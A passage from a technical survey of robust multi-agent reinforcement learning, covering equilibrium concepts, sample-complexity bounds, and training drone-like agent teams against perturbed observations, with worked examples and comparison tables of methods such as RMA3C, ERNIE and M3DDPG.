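A linear program can find a Nash equilibrium of a one-step, two-player zero-sum game with known rewards in polynomial time. McMahan and colleagues prove that uncertainty about the rewards is enough to make computing a robust Nash equilibrium of such a game *PPAD-hard*. Problems in the class PPAD always have a solution, but nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for the hardest of them. PPAD-hardness is therefore strong evidence, but not proof, that no fast general method exists.

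The difficulty arises because each player has its own nature, so the worst-case returns no longer sum to zero. This makes the game closer to a general two-player game, where finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-hard even without uncertainty.

Some uncertainty sets avoid the problem. McMahan and colleagues give a polynomial-time method for a class of two-player zero-sum robust games, including those whose uncertainty sets limit each reward error separately or limit the sum of the absolute errors. If every reward has the same error limit, as in the load-lifting game, the penalty is constant and doesn't affect the players' choices.

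The hardness result also matters less for a team with one shared reward and one uncertainty set. If every drone sees the full state and the set is rectangular over joint actions, a program can work backwards from the last step and, in each state, pick the joint action with the highest worst-case score. The result is the joint plan with the best worst-case score, which is also a robust Nash equilibrium. The obstacle is the number of joint actions the program has to compare.

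### Coordinating through a shared random signal

Because Nash equilibria are hard to compute, most of the theory aims for a weaker concept, the *coarse correlated equilibrium* (CCE). Here the agents may coordinate their random choices. An imaginary device draws a joint action and privately recommends to each agent its own part. Each agent must decide beforehand whether to follow the device or ignore it. The joint policy $\pi$ is a robust CCE if, for every agent $i$ and starting state $s$,

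$$V_i^{\pi}(s)\ \ge\ \max_{\pi_i'}\ V_i^{\pi_i'\times\pi_{-i}}(s),$$

where $V_i$ is agent $i$'s worst-case return and $\pi_i'$ is any policy that it could follow while the others obey their recommendations. In an *ε-robust* CCE, ignoring the device raises an agent's worst-case return by at most $\varepsilon$.

In the load-lifting game, two drones are guaranteed 8 if both go north, 2 if both go south and −2 if they split up. Suppose a control station tosses a coin and sends both north on heads and both south on tails. Their guaranteed return averages 5. If one drone ignores the coin while the other follows it, the return falls to 3 if it always flies north and 0 if it always flies south, so the plan is a robust CCE, even though both going north would guarantee 8. The CCEs of this game guarantee anything from about 0.86 to 8, so the weaker concept is no better for selecting a good plan.

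The word "coarse" means that each agent decides whether to disobey before it hears its recommendation. Suppose a device picks evenly among the six outcomes of rock, paper, scissors that are not ties, and tells each player its move. Both players average zero, and neither gains by committing to a fixed move in advance, so this is a CCE. But a player told to play rock knows that the opponent has paper or scissors, and could gain half a point on average by playing scissors instead. A *correlated equilibrium* rules this out by requiring that no agent gain from disobeying after it hears its recommendation.

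A real team would need a way to share the signal. A control station could track the full state and radio a recommendation to each drone at every step. Alternatively, the drones could carry the same list of random numbers, with synchronised clocks and the same estimate of the state. The shared list removes the need for a radio link but lets every drone work out the others' recommendations. This knowledge is harmless as long as all the drones follow their programs, but a hijacked drone could exploit it.

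The signal can also fail. If the two lifting drones lose contact with the station and each tosses its own coin, they split up half the time and their guaranteed return falls from 5 to 1.5. The uncertainty set covers only errors in rewards or transitions, so it doesn't account for the loss of the signal.

### The curse of multiagency

A linear program can compute a CCE in time polynomial in the size of the reward table, but the table has an entry for every joint action. Ten agents with five actions each have $5^{10}=9{,}765{,}625$ joint actions in every state. This exponential growth, called the *curse of multiagency*, increases both the computing time and the number of samples needed.

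Most of the sample bounds assume a *generative model*, a simulator that can start from any state and joint action and return a random next state. Shi and colleagues sample every pair of state and joint action equally often to estimate a transition table. Their algorithm works backwards from the last step, calculates each agent's worst-case score for every joint action, and solves the resulting one-step game in each state. It can find a robust Nash equilibrium if its solver can find Nash equilibria of the one-step games, but the number of samples it needs grows with the number of joint actions.

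The algorithm in Wang's 2026 preprint avoids estimating the whole table. It also works backwards, but in each state the agents play the one-step game repeatedly. In each round they draw a joint action from their current strategies, the simulator returns a batch of next states for that joint action alone, and every agent uses the same batch to update its own strategy. The update rule ensures that over many rounds an agent does nearly as well as it would have done with its best fixed action. When every agent does this, the average of their play is close to a CCE.

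A batch of next states is necessary because a single one gives a biased estimate of the robust backup. For the evenly split row in the earlier coin-toss example, a single next state gives $1/4$ on average, although the true worst-case value is 0. With $n$ samples, the average error is at most the range of the next-state values divided by $2\sqrt{n}$. Greater accuracy therefore requires larger batches, which is one reason Wang's bound grows with $1/\varepsilon^4$ instead of $1/\varepsilon^2$.

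Two other results avoid the curse of multiagency by changing the uncertainty set. *Minimax-Optimal Multi-Agent Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Jiao and Li, 2024) uses the contamination set. *Breaking the Curse of Multiagency in Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Gai and colleagues, 2025) uses a set in which each agent averages over its teammates' actions before considering the worst case.

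In the table, $S$ is the number of states, $A_i$ is the number of actions available to agent $i$, $A_*$ is the largest $A_i$, and $H$ is the number of steps. Rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step. The smallest radius of any agent is $\rho$, and $D=\min\{H,1/\rho\}$. The formulas omit constants and logarithms. The last two columns give the value per state for ten agents with five actions each, at $H=10$ and $\rho=0.1$, which gives $D=10$.

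| Result | Uncertainty set | Equilibrium | Sufficient samples | Per state, $\varepsilon=1$ | Per state, $\varepsilon=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues, 2024 | Total variation, for each joint action | Nash, correlated or CCE | $SH^3D\prod_i A_i/\varepsilon^2$ | $9.8\times10^{10}$ | $9.8\times10^{12}$ |
| Jiao and Li, 2024 | Contamination | CCE | $SH^3D\sum_i A_i/\varepsilon^2$ | $5\times10^{5}$ | $5\times10^{7}$ |
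| Shi, Gai and colleagues, 2025 | Total variation, after averaging over teammates | CCE | $SH^6D\sum_i A_i/\varepsilon^4$ | $5\times10^{8}$ | $5\times10^{12}$ |
| Wang, 2026 | Total variation, for each joint action | CCE | $SA_*H^5D^4/\varepsilon^4$ | $5\times10^{9}$ | $5\times10^{13}$ |

Wang's bound and the 2024 bound of Shi and colleagues use the same uncertainty set, so they can be compared directly. Wang's is smaller when

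$$\frac{\prod_i A_i}{A_*}\ >\ \frac{H^2D^3}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

The left side is 1,953,125 in the example. At $\varepsilon=1$ the right side is 100,000, and Wang's bound is about 20 times smaller. At $\varepsilon=0.1$ the right side is 10 million, and Wang's bound is about five times larger. The bounds cross near $\varepsilon=0.23$. Since the total reward can't exceed 10, Wang's method has the smaller bound only if the designer accepts an error of more than about 2 per cent of the maximum. Both theorems apply at these values, because Wang requires at least two steps and $\varepsilon\le1$, while Shi and colleagues require positive radii and $\varepsilon\le\sqrt{D}$, which is about 3.16 here.

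The omitted constants are large. For 1,000 states, 95 per cent confidence and $\varepsilon=1$, the settings in Wang's theorem give about $1.8\times10^{13}$ queries per state. A simulator that answered a million queries a second would take nearly 600 years to cover all 1,000 states. These bounds are most useful for showing how the required number of queries grows, not for setting training budgets.

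Shi and colleagues also prove a lower bound of order $SH^3DA_*/\varepsilon^2$ for their sampling scheme, under conditions that include a horizon of at least 12 steps. With fewer samples, any method fails on some game with probability at least one eighth. Their upper bound matches this except that the number of joint actions replaces $A_*$. Both bounds fall as the radius rises above $1/H$, because a larger radius brings the worst-case values of different states closer together and errors in the transition table then matter less. A team may therefore need fewer samples to learn a more robust equilibrium.

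An algorithm that avoids the curse can find a CCE with few samples without finding how a cooperative team can complete its mission. Suppose only one of the 9,765,625 joint actions leads to success. A learner with no other information would have to try about half of them on average to find it. But if at least two drones choose the wrong action, no drone can fix the mission alone, so their failed plan is already a CCE.

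### What each set means physically

Shi and colleagues and Wang both use a total-variation set with a separate allowance for each joint action. This suits a disturbance that depends on what the whole team is doing. For example, the air one drone pushes down hits another only when the first is flying above the second.

A total power failure that occurs at a fixed rate, regardless of the drones' actions, would fit the contamination set. This set is smaller than a total-variation set of the same radius. If a radio message gets through 10% of the time in the nominal model, a total-variation set of radius 0.1 includes the possibility that it never gets through, but in a contamination set of that radius it always has at least a 9% chance.

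The form of the contamination set explains much of the difference in the table. The worst state is the same whatever the agents do, so the penalty for contamination doesn't depend on their actions. A single sample gives an unbiased estimate of the rest. In a two-player zero-sum game, the two players' robust values add up to the same constant in every state, so the game stays easy to solve, and Jiao and Li obtain a robust Nash equilibrium with the same number of samples. They also prove a lower bound that matches their general result, except that it has $A_*$ in place of the sum of the $A_i$.

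The uncertainty set of Shi, Gai and colleagues treats teammates as part of the environment. Suppose drone 2 flies above drone 1 half the time. Drone 1 averages its chance of sinking over the two cases, and nature can change that average by up to $\rho$. This gives nature at least as much power as the standard set, which limits each case separately, so a return guaranteed under the averaged set also holds under the standard one. But the averaged set changes whenever drone 2 changes its policy, so a designer can't write down a fixed list of disturbances before training. *Taming the Curses of Multiagency in Robust Markov Games* (Gai and Shi, 2026) defends the approach on the grounds that people also respond to the combined uncertainty that others create. This makes the set a reasonable model of human players, but the argument seems less relevant to designing a drone team.

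### Learning without a simulator

A team in the field can't choose which state to restart from. *Sample-Efficient Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Online Interaction* (Farhat, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that learn by running whole episodes in the nominal environment. The paper measures *regret*, the sum of how far each episode's policy was from a robust equilibrium. If regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes, the average distance shrinks to zero.

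The algorithm estimates the transition table from past episodes and adds a bonus to the worst-case score of joint actions that the team has rarely tried. It then computes an equilibrium from these scores, runs it for one episode and records the result. The bonus encourages exploration, which worst-case scoring would otherwise discourage.

For total-variation sets, however, Farhat and colleagues construct a game in which every algorithm's regret grows in proportion to the number of episodes, so the team never learns. Nature can send the team to states that never occur in the nominal environment, so the team has no data on how to act there. For example, a drone that has only flown in calm air can't learn from experience how to recover after a gust flips it over.

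To get around this, Farhat and colleagues assume that every agent has inescapable failure states that yield no reward. Nature's most harmful option is then always to cause a failure, and the team has nothing to learn about what to do afterwards. The assumption fits a crash better than a gust from which a skilled pilot could recover. With this assumption, the number of samples needed grows as in the 2024 bound of Shi and colleagues, so it still depends on the number of joint actions.

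Measuring distance by the *Kullback-Leibler divergence* avoids the assumption, because this divergence is infinite for any model that reaches a state the nominal model never reaches. But the sample bound then contains the factor $e^{2H^2}$, which is about $10^{87}$ for $H = 10$ steps. Farhat and colleagues note that one can replace this factor with the inverse of the smallest positive transition probability, which can also be large.

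They also prove that regret must grow with the square root of the number of joint actions in some games, even when nature can't reach unfamiliar states. They suggest that the curse may be unavoidable because agents need the whole transition table to find the worst case. Wang's algorithm is evidence against that explanation, since it finds a robust CCE without estimating the table. It doesn't contradict the lower bound, which concerns Nash equilibria, for which exponential growth is expected even without uncertainty. Wang's method also needs a simulator. It remains open whether a team could avoid the curse without a simulator or a change to the uncertainty set.

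### From tables to neural networks

All the bounds so far require a finite list of states. If three drones fly in a cube ten metres across and each position is rounded to ten centimetres, there are $10^{18}$ combinations of positions, before counting speeds.

Gai and Shi replace the list with *linear function approximation*. Each agent describes a state and its own action by $d$ numbers, called features. The average reward and next-state probabilities must be linear in those features, whatever policies the teammates follow. For the set that averages over teammates, their algorithm uses a simulator to find an $\varepsilon$-robust CCE from about $H^9d^3/\varepsilon^4$ samples. This bound doesn't depend directly on the number of states, so there can be infinitely many. The algorithm samples at most $d(d+1)/2$ state-action pairs for each agent and estimates the rest by regression. If no compact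 features exist and the designer uses one feature per state and action, $d$ becomes $SA_*$ and the advantage disappears.

Gai and Shi also give a regret bound for learning from whole trajectories, but they allow the learner to sample from an approximately worst-case environment inside the uncertainty set. This is realistic in a simulator, where training programmes in robotics and driving already generate difficult scenarios on purpose. It is much less realistic for a team that must learn in the field, where it cannot choose conditions such as the wind. Regret grows with the square root of the number of rounds $T$, but each round contains far more than one episode. With the settings in the theorem, each round runs $T$ inner iterations, and each iteration collects about $T$ trajectories for each agent and step, so the total number of trajectories grows with $T^3$.

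The deep networks used in practice don't meet the conditions of these theorems. They learn their features during training, and nothing ensures that the transitions are linear in those features. Their policies often rely on partial observations, whereas the theorems assume that every agent knows the full state. Training also adjusts the weights in small steps instead of solving for an equilibrium in every state. So none of the bounds shows how much data a robust version of MADDPG or MAPPO needs, or whether it reaches an equilibrium.

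The bias in the robust backup still matters for these methods. A replay buffer normally holds one next state for each stored step, and with continuous positions the same state and joint action almost never recur. A deep method that uses a total-variation set must therefore restart the simulator many times from the same state or approximate the worst case some other way.

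## Theory and simulation: training against perturbed observations

In the robust Markov games of the last two sections, nature alters transitions and rewards, but every agent still sees the true state. When a sensor is faulty or hacked, transitions and rewards follow the nominal model exactly, but the policy acts on an incorrect observation of the state.

### A wrong reading in an unchanged world

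Suppose a drone hovers one metre west of a wall, but its position fix places it two metres further west. Nothing in the environment has changed, but the policy picks an action suited to a drone three metres from the wall, and the drone flies into the wall.

A gust could cause the same crash, but it pushes the drone regardless of the drone's policy. A false reading can only make the drone take an action that its policy would choose if it were somewhere nearby. A drone that ignores its sensors is immune to false readings but useless for most missions, so training has to find a policy that uses its readings without depending too much on any one of them.

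Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, model this for a single agent. An adversary sees the true state $s$ and shows the agent a reading $\hat{s}$ from a permitted set $B(s)$, such as all positions within two metres. The value of a fixed policy under the most harmful adversary satisfies

$$\tilde V_\pi(s)=\min_{\hat{s}\in B(s)}\ \sum_a \pi(a\mid\hat{s})\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\big(R(s,a,s')+\gamma\tilde V_\pi(s')\big).$$

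The false reading appears only inside the policy. The reward and the next state still depend on the true state.

The adversary picks whichever sensor reading does the most harm to the current policy. Ordinary sensor noise, by contrast, has fixed probabilities, so a partially observable model can describe it.

### Penalising changes of action

Zhang and colleagues prove a limit on the damage:

$$\max_s\big(V_\pi(s)-\tilde V_\pi(s)\big)\ \le\ 2\Big(1+\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big)R_{\max}\ \max_s\max_{\hat{s}\in B(s)} D_{\mathrm{TV}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s),\pi(\cdot\mid\hat{s})\big).$$

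Here $R_{\max}$ is the largest absolute reward, and $D_{\mathrm{TV}}$ is the total-variation distance between the action probabilities under the true reading and the false one. A policy whose action probabilities hardly change within $B(s)$ can't lose much reward.

Total variation is awkward to compute for many policies, but it never exceeds the square root of half the Kullback-Leibler divergence. Zhang and colleagues therefore add a penalty to the loss of a standard algorithm such as PPO. In its basic form the penalty is

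$$\mathcal{R}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[\max_{\hat{s}\in B(s)}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid\hat{s})\big)\Big],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights. The training code looks for the permitted reading that changes the action probabilities most, then adjusts the weights to shrink that change. If the policy draws a speed from a normal distribution with mean $\mu(s)$ and fixed spread $\sigma$, the divergence is $(\mu(s)-\mu(\hat{s}))^2/2\sigma^2$. A false fix that shifts the mean by 0.2 metres per second, with a spread of 0.5, costs 0.08.

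The bound supports using the penalty, but it is often too loose to predict performance. With $\gamma=0.95$ and rewards between −1 and 1, returns lie between −20 and 20, and the bound multiplies the distance between action probabilities by 762. It therefore exceeds the whole range of 40 once that distance is more than about 0.05. The side-by-side argument used earlier for errors in the transition table gives a tighter bound. At a distance of 0.1, it limits the loss to 27.6, compared with 76 from the formula.

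The penalty is also the same for every change of action, whether a false reading makes a drone switch between two equally good routes or fly into a wall.

Zhang and colleagues tested their method on ten simulated single-agent tasks and report that it was much more robust under strong attacks. On several tasks it also improved performance without an attack. Simply mixing attacked readings into the training data was less successful, because it often destabilised training or gave little protection against strong attacks.

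### Why no policy is best in every state

*What is the Solution for State-Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning?* (Han, Su and colleagues, 2022) extends the model to a team with a shared reward. In its *state-adversarial Markov game*, every agent has its own adversary, so three drones can each receive a different false observation at the same moment. Agent $i$ follows a policy $\pi^i(a^i\mid\rho^i)$ that depends only on its current reading $\rho^i$. If the adversaries' rules are fixed, the game reduces to a Dec-POMDP.

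For any fixed team policy there is a worst set of adversaries. Han and colleagues show with a small game that there may be no best team policy to set against them. Two agents choose between two actions:

| True state | Both choose the same action | They choose different actions |
|---|---|---|
| State 1 | Earn 1, move to state 2 | Earn 0, stay |
| State 2 | Earn 0, move to state 1 | Earn 1, stay |

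Each adversary can show its agent either state. With $\gamma=0.99$, a team that earned 1 at every step would collect 100. The worst-case returns are:

| Policy | Starting in state 1 | Starting in state 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Same action in state 1, different in state 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Always different actions | 0 | 100 |
| Always the same action | 50.25 | 49.75 |
| Each agent tosses a fair coin | 50 | 50 |

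The policy in the top row would earn 100 from either state if the readings were true, but the adversaries can defeat it by swapping the readings for the two states. To be best from both states, a policy would have to guarantee 100 from state 2, so the agents would have to choose different actions whatever readings they received in that state. The adversaries can show them the same readings in state 1, where choosing different actions earns nothing. Choosing actions by coin toss guarantees 50 from state 1, so no policy is best from both states.

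When observations are perturbed, an agent's response to a given reading has to work for every true state that could produce that reading, whereas an agent facing only uncertain transitions can choose its action for each true state separately.

Han and colleagues also argue that a robust Nash equilibrium, in which the policies of agents and adversaries are best replies from every state at once, need not exist. Their proof uses a variant of the same game, in which the team stays in state 1 if the agents choose the same action there and moves to state 2 if they choose different ones. This game doesn't prove the claim, because it has an equilibrium in which both agents choose by tossing a fair coin. Neither agent can change the chance of a match by changing its policy alone, and false observations don't affect the coin tosses.

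The claim is still correct, as a simpler example shows. Suppose a drone faces either a left fork, where only a left turn earns a reward, or a right fork, where only a right turn does. The fork never changes, but the adversary can make the drone's reading show either kind. In equilibrium, the drone must turn left on every reading the adversary ever shows at the left fork and right on every reading it ever shows at the right fork, so the two forks can never share a reading. But then the drone always turns correctly, and the adversary would do better to swap the readings. Therefore, no pair of policies is an equilibrium. Adding a second drone whose actions don't matter turns this into a team example.

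To avoid the conflict between states, Han and colleagues average over where an episode starts. Their *robust agent policy* maximises the *worst-case expected state value*:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{s_0}\big[\bar V_\pi(s_0)\big]\;=\;\max_\pi\min_\chi\ \sum_{s_0}\Pr(s_0)\,V_{\pi,\chi}(s_0),$$

where $\chi$ is the adversaries' joint policy and $\bar V_\pi(s_0)$ is the worst-case value from starting state $s_0$. With finitely many states and actions, a maximum always exists, because the objective is continuous and the set of policies is closed and bounded.

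The new objective resolves the conflict by weighting each state by the probability that the team starts there. In the two-state game, the adversaries can show the same readings in both states. When they do, the returns from the two states add up to 100. If both starting states are equally likely, no policy can guarantee more than 50 on average, and the last three policies in the table tie. If the team starts in state 2 even slightly more often, always choosing different actions becomes best, although it earns nothing from state 1. A designer who uses this objective therefore needs to know how often missions start in each state.

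The rule that agents act only on their current reading also causes much of the difficulty. Suppose every episode starts in state 1 and the agents know it. Without memory, they can guarantee at most 50.25. If they could count steps, they could choose the same action on the first step and different actions afterward, and earn the full 100 without using their sensors. Han and colleagues leave policies with memory to later work because of the computation they require. A real drone can compare a suspicious position fix with its earlier fixes and commands, so it may fare better than this theory suggests.

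### A condition under which equilibria exist

He, Han and colleagues (2023) prove in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with State Uncertainty* that a robust equilibrium does exist in a closely related game, under certain conditions. All six also worked on Han and colleagues' paper, so the difference in results reflects different assumptions more than a dispute between research groups.

According to Han and colleagues, the decisive condition is that the adversary's policy is a *bijection*, meaning it never shows the same reading for two different true states. If that policy is also fixed, the adversary has only renamed the states. Agents can learn the new names, and the problem becomes an ordinary Markov game, which has an equilibrium. In the two-state game, the adversaries could swap the states but couldn't make them look identical.

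Requiring perturbations to be bijections protects the agents less if the adversary can choose among bijections after the agents have adapted. At the fork, accurate and swapped readings are both bijections, and the adversary still gains by switching between them.

Memory may also matter. *Robustness to Multi-Modal Environment Uncertainty in MARL using Curriculum Learning* (2023) describes He and colleagues' game as equivalent to a finite two-player zero-sum game with perfect recall, in which players never forget what they knew, whereas Han and colleagues' agents forget every earlier reading.

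Using this theory, He and colleagues derive two methods. The first is a Q-learning method with a convergence guarantee, which they checked on a two-player game. The second is an actor-critic method for larger problems, which they report outperformed several ordinary and robust alternatives when the agents' state information was wrong.

### Training every agent with its own adversary

Han and colleagues' algorithm, RMA3C, adds an adversary network for each agent to a MADDPG-style actor-critic method. At every step of training:

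1. Each adversary receives the true state and draws a false reading for its agent. No coordinate may be off by more than the budget $d$.
2. Each actor chooses an action from its false reading, with some noise for exploration.
3. The simulator moves on from the true state, and the buffer stores the true states, the joint action and the reward.
4. The centralised critic learns $Q(s,a)$ from these true records.
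5. The actors' weights move in the direction that raises the critic's estimate, and the adversaries' weights move in the direction that lowers it.

The critic doesn't need false readings as input, because they affect the return only through the actions they cause. In the last step, *gradient descent ascent*, the actors' learning rate is ten times that of the adversaries. Han and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure may not converge, so the existence theorem doesn't guarantee that RMA3C finds a robust agent policy.

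They tested it in four of Lowe and colleagues' simulated environments with a budget of $d=1$. They used three agents in cooperative navigation. In exchange target, each of two agents has a target that only the other knows. In keep-away, an opponent tries to block an agent from its target. In physical deception, two agents try to hide from an opponent which of two landmarks is the target.

The baselines were MADDPG, M3DDPG and MAPPO. Han and colleagues saved the adversaries from the end of RMA3C's training and used them to disturb the baselines as well. The table gives mean rewards over 2,000 test episodes, averaged over ten runs. MAPPO appears only in the fully cooperative tasks.

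| Method and observations | Cooperative navigation | Exchange target | Keep-away | Physical deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MADDPG, correct observations | −388.59 | −45.79 | −8.80 | 3.03 |
| MADDPG, learned adversary | −537.56 | −71.65 | −14.72 | −0.95 |
| M3DDPG, learned adversary | −515.85 | −70.68 | −13.51 | −0.70 |
| MAPPO, learned adversary | −572.39 | −109.26 | – | – |
| RMA3C, learned adversary | −400.82 | −50.23 | −9.64 | 1.23 |

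In cooperative navigation, RMA3C with attacked observations performed nearly as well as MADDPG with correct ones. M3DDPG, which is trained to handle hostile teammates, did only slightly better than MADDPG when observations were false. RMA3C also had the best scores under random noise. In cooperative navigation, for example, it scored −390.20, compared with −478.96 for M3DDPG.

Han and colleagues claim a gain of up to 58.46 per cent. That figure compares RMA3C's average reward of −47.02 with MAPPO's −113.19 over the last 1,000 episodes of training on the exchange target task. MAPPO was the weakest baseline in that comparison. The gain over M3DDPG was 38 per cent, and 29 per cent in the tests after training. Percentage gains on negative scores also depend on where zero falls on the scale, so the raw rewards are more informative.

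The advantage nearly disappeared in a larger team. With six agents in cooperative navigation, RMA3C scored −3,079 and MAPPO −3,122, a difference of 1.4 per cent.

The attack used in these tests was also used to train RMA3C. Han and colleagues don't report training a new challenger against each finished policy, as Littman did, so the table shows robustness to one strong adversary, and the worst case remains unknown. They also don't report RMA3C's scores with correct observations, which would show how much performance it gives up for robustness.

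### What smoothness can and cannot promise a team

Bukharin, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial Regularization*, apply the smoothness penalty to teams. Their method, ERNIE, trains policies to be *Lipschitz continuous*, which puts a fixed limit on how fast the action probabilities can change with the state:

$$\lVert\pi(\cdot\mid s)-\pi(\cdot\mid s')\rVert_1\ \le\ L\,\lVert s-s'\rVert .$$

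A small $L$ means a smooth policy. ERNIE penalises the largest divergence between each agent $k$'s action probabilities at the observation $o_k$ and at $o_k+\delta$, over all perturbations $\delta$ within the budget. *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which uses ERNIE as a baseline, gives the Kullback-Leibler divergence as one possible measure.

Such training can be unstable, because a small change in the attack can require a large change in the policy. Bukharin and colleagues therefore treat it as a *Stackelberg game*, in which the policy leads and the attack follows. Each policy update takes into account how the attack will respond.

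Their Lipschitz argument has several parts. If rewards and transitions vary smoothly with the state, so does the value of each action. A nearly optimal smooth policy then exists, because one can turn these values into action probabilities with a *softmax*, which gives better actions higher probability without sudden jumps. The robustness result needs no smooth environment. If every reading is off by at most $\epsilon$ and rewards lie between −1 and 1, the policy's value changes by at most

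$$\frac{2L\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

This is the same kind of guarantee as Zhang and colleagues' bound, but about twice as loose at $\gamma=0.95$. It covers only false observations, not changed dynamics or a rogue teammate.

Bukharin and colleagues say that all these results apply to cooperative teams if one treats the team as a single agent with a joint state and a joint action. That works for the robustness bound, but $L$ must then describe the whole team. If a false reading can change each drone's action probabilities by 5 per cent, the joint probabilities for three drones can change by about 14 per cent.

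A nearly optimal smooth policy may not exist when drones choose independently, even if one exists when their actions are chosen jointly. Suppose two drones must each commit to a west or an east target, and they earn nothing if they pick the same one. The drone further west should take the west target, and the other should take the east. If the policy changes smoothly as drone 1 moves from west of drone 2 to east of it, at some position drone 1 must choose each target with probability one half. There, the drones pick the same target half the time, whatever drone 2 does. A softmax over joint actions avoids this by dividing the probability between the two good assignments, but the drones would need a shared random signal to carry it out. They can also avoid it by switching abruptly, which gives up smoothness, or by never switching, which gives up the shorter routes.

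This means a strong smoothness penalty may interfere with dividing up the work, which is often the main thing a team has to learn. Smoothness can still be useful in practice, since a moving drone can usually correct a bad choice at the next step.

ERNIE also has an extension for malicious teammates, which penalises changes in the team's estimated return when some agents' actions change. Bukharin and colleagues report that ERNIE improved robustness to observation noise, changed dynamics and malicious actions in traffic-light control and particle environments, without losing efficiency. The separate penalty for actions is a sensible precaution, since Li, Mao and colleagues find that robustness to observation noise is only weakly related to robustness to action noise.

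### Path finding under attack

*Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (Ahmed, 2026) combines several of these ideas. Four agents share one policy network and must reach their goals on an 8-by-8 grid within 64 steps. Each agent sees a 5-by-5 window with three binary layers, which show obstacles, other agents and the direction of its goal. If a false reading makes one agent turn into another's path, the other has to wait, and this can block the whole team.

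The attacker may change each entry of the observation by up to $\epsilon$, as long as the entry stays between 0 and 1. It tries to make the policy choose a different action than it would have chosen from the correct observation, but this is not necessarily the attack that would harm the team most.

Ahmed's first recipe, Adv-PPO, minimises

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{PPO}}+c_v\mathcal{L}_V-c_H H+\beta R_{\mathrm{TR}}+\kappa R_{\mathrm{SA}}.$$

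The first three terms are the usual PPO policy loss, the critic's loss and a bonus for keeping actions random. The training code computes them with attacked observations in 30 per cent of cases. $R_{\mathrm{SA}}$ is Zhang and colleagues' penalty for the worst perturbation, with a budget of 0.15. $R_{\mathrm{TR}}$ is a version that needs less computation and uses a random perturbation of up to 0.08. The weight $\kappa$ stays at zero for the first 5 per cent of training and then rises gradually, so the policy can learn the task first. Ahmed also keeps the version of the policy that does best under attack on separate validation episodes, instead of the one with the highest ordinary reward.

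The attacked observations come from a frozen, ordinary PPO policy. In early experiments, Ahmed let the source of the attacks change along with the policy being trained, and that policy soon became almost deterministic and stopped exploring.

The second recipe fine-tunes the result with a term called MACER. The training code adds Gaussian noise of width $\sigma$ to an observation several times and records how often the policy picks its usual action ($p_A$) and the most common alternative ($p_B$). If the two agree on the usual action as the most common choice, the added loss is

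$$\max\Big(0,\ m-\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)\Big),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function and $m$ is a target margin. With $\sigma=0.1$ and $m=0.2$, the loss disappears when, for example, the usual action wins about 97.7 per cent of the time and the alternative takes the rest. The margin comes with a proof that small perturbations can't change the majority choice. The proof applies to a policy that takes such a vote before every move, however, and the deployed policy doesn't. Adding the vote lowers success without an attack to about 65 per cent.

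Ahmed tested 21 disturbances of various kinds and strengths, with 30 episodes each. Ten were gradient attacks, which use the network's own gradients to find harmful changes. Five took a single large step, and five took ten smaller ones. The rest were random sensor faults. Success is the share of agents that reach their goals.

| Method | No attack | Mean over 21 settings | Worst setting |
|---|---|---|---|
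| PPO | 95.8% | 73.3% | 2.5% |
| Adv-PPO | 96.7% | 92.4% | 59.2% |
| Adv-PPO with MACER | 95.0 ± 0.8% | 94.8 ± 0.3% | 77.5 ± 6.0% |
| Adv-PPO, then MACER on recorded episodes | 57.5% | 61.4% | 0.8% |

Each setting has only 120 agents, so the gap between 95.8 and 96.7 per cent without an attack is one agent. The bottom row shows that smoothness alone isn't enough. The policy in that row has the largest proven margin, but it learned from another policy's episodes and fails in situations the other policy never reached.

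The figure of 2.5 per cent for plain PPO needs caution. Ahmed attributes it to a single-step attack with a budget of 0.20. Yet in a separate check with the same budget, ten-step attacks left PPO with 72.5 per cent success even at the worst of five random starts, although more steps normally make an attack stronger. This check gives a more believable picture of the gains:

| Method | Budget 0.20 | Budget 0.30 |
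|---|---|---|
| PPO | 72.5% | 42.5% |
| Adv-PPO | 79.2% | 68.3% |
| Adv-PPO with MACER | 82.5% | 75.8% |

The budgets also suit these observations poorly. Every correct entry is 0 or 1, so rounding each entry would undo any attack with a budget below 0.5, but Ahmed deliberately rules out any processing between the sensor and the policy. A camera that reports a nonexistent wall changes an entry from 0 to 1, which rounding can't repair and which far exceeds the training budget of 0.15. Of the 21 settings, the random ones that flip scattered entries or blank out a whole layer come closest to such a fault.

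## Simulation: minimax actor-critic methods

A drone with perfect sensors can still fail when the agents around it behave differently than they did in training. M3DDPG, the minimax version of MADDPG by Li and colleagues, trains each agent as if all the others were working against it. M3DDPG uses MADDPG's centralised critic to estimate which of the other agents' actions would harm it most.

### Everyone against agent i

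For agent $i$ with the deterministic policy $\mu_i$, the objective is

$$\max_{\mu_i}\ \mathbb{E}_{s_0}\Big[\min_{a_{-i}}\ Q_{M,i}(s_0,a_i,a_{-i})\Big],\qquad a_i=\mu_i(o_i),$$

where $a_{-i}$ stands for the actions of all the other agents. The critic $Q_{M,i}$ satisfies

$$Q_{M,i}(s,a)=r_i(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\min_{a'_{-i}}\ Q_{M,i}(s',a'_i,a'_{-i})\Big],\qquad a'_i=\mu_i(o'_i).$$

This is the current reward plus the discounted value of the next state, assuming all other agents choose their most harmful actions there and at every later step.

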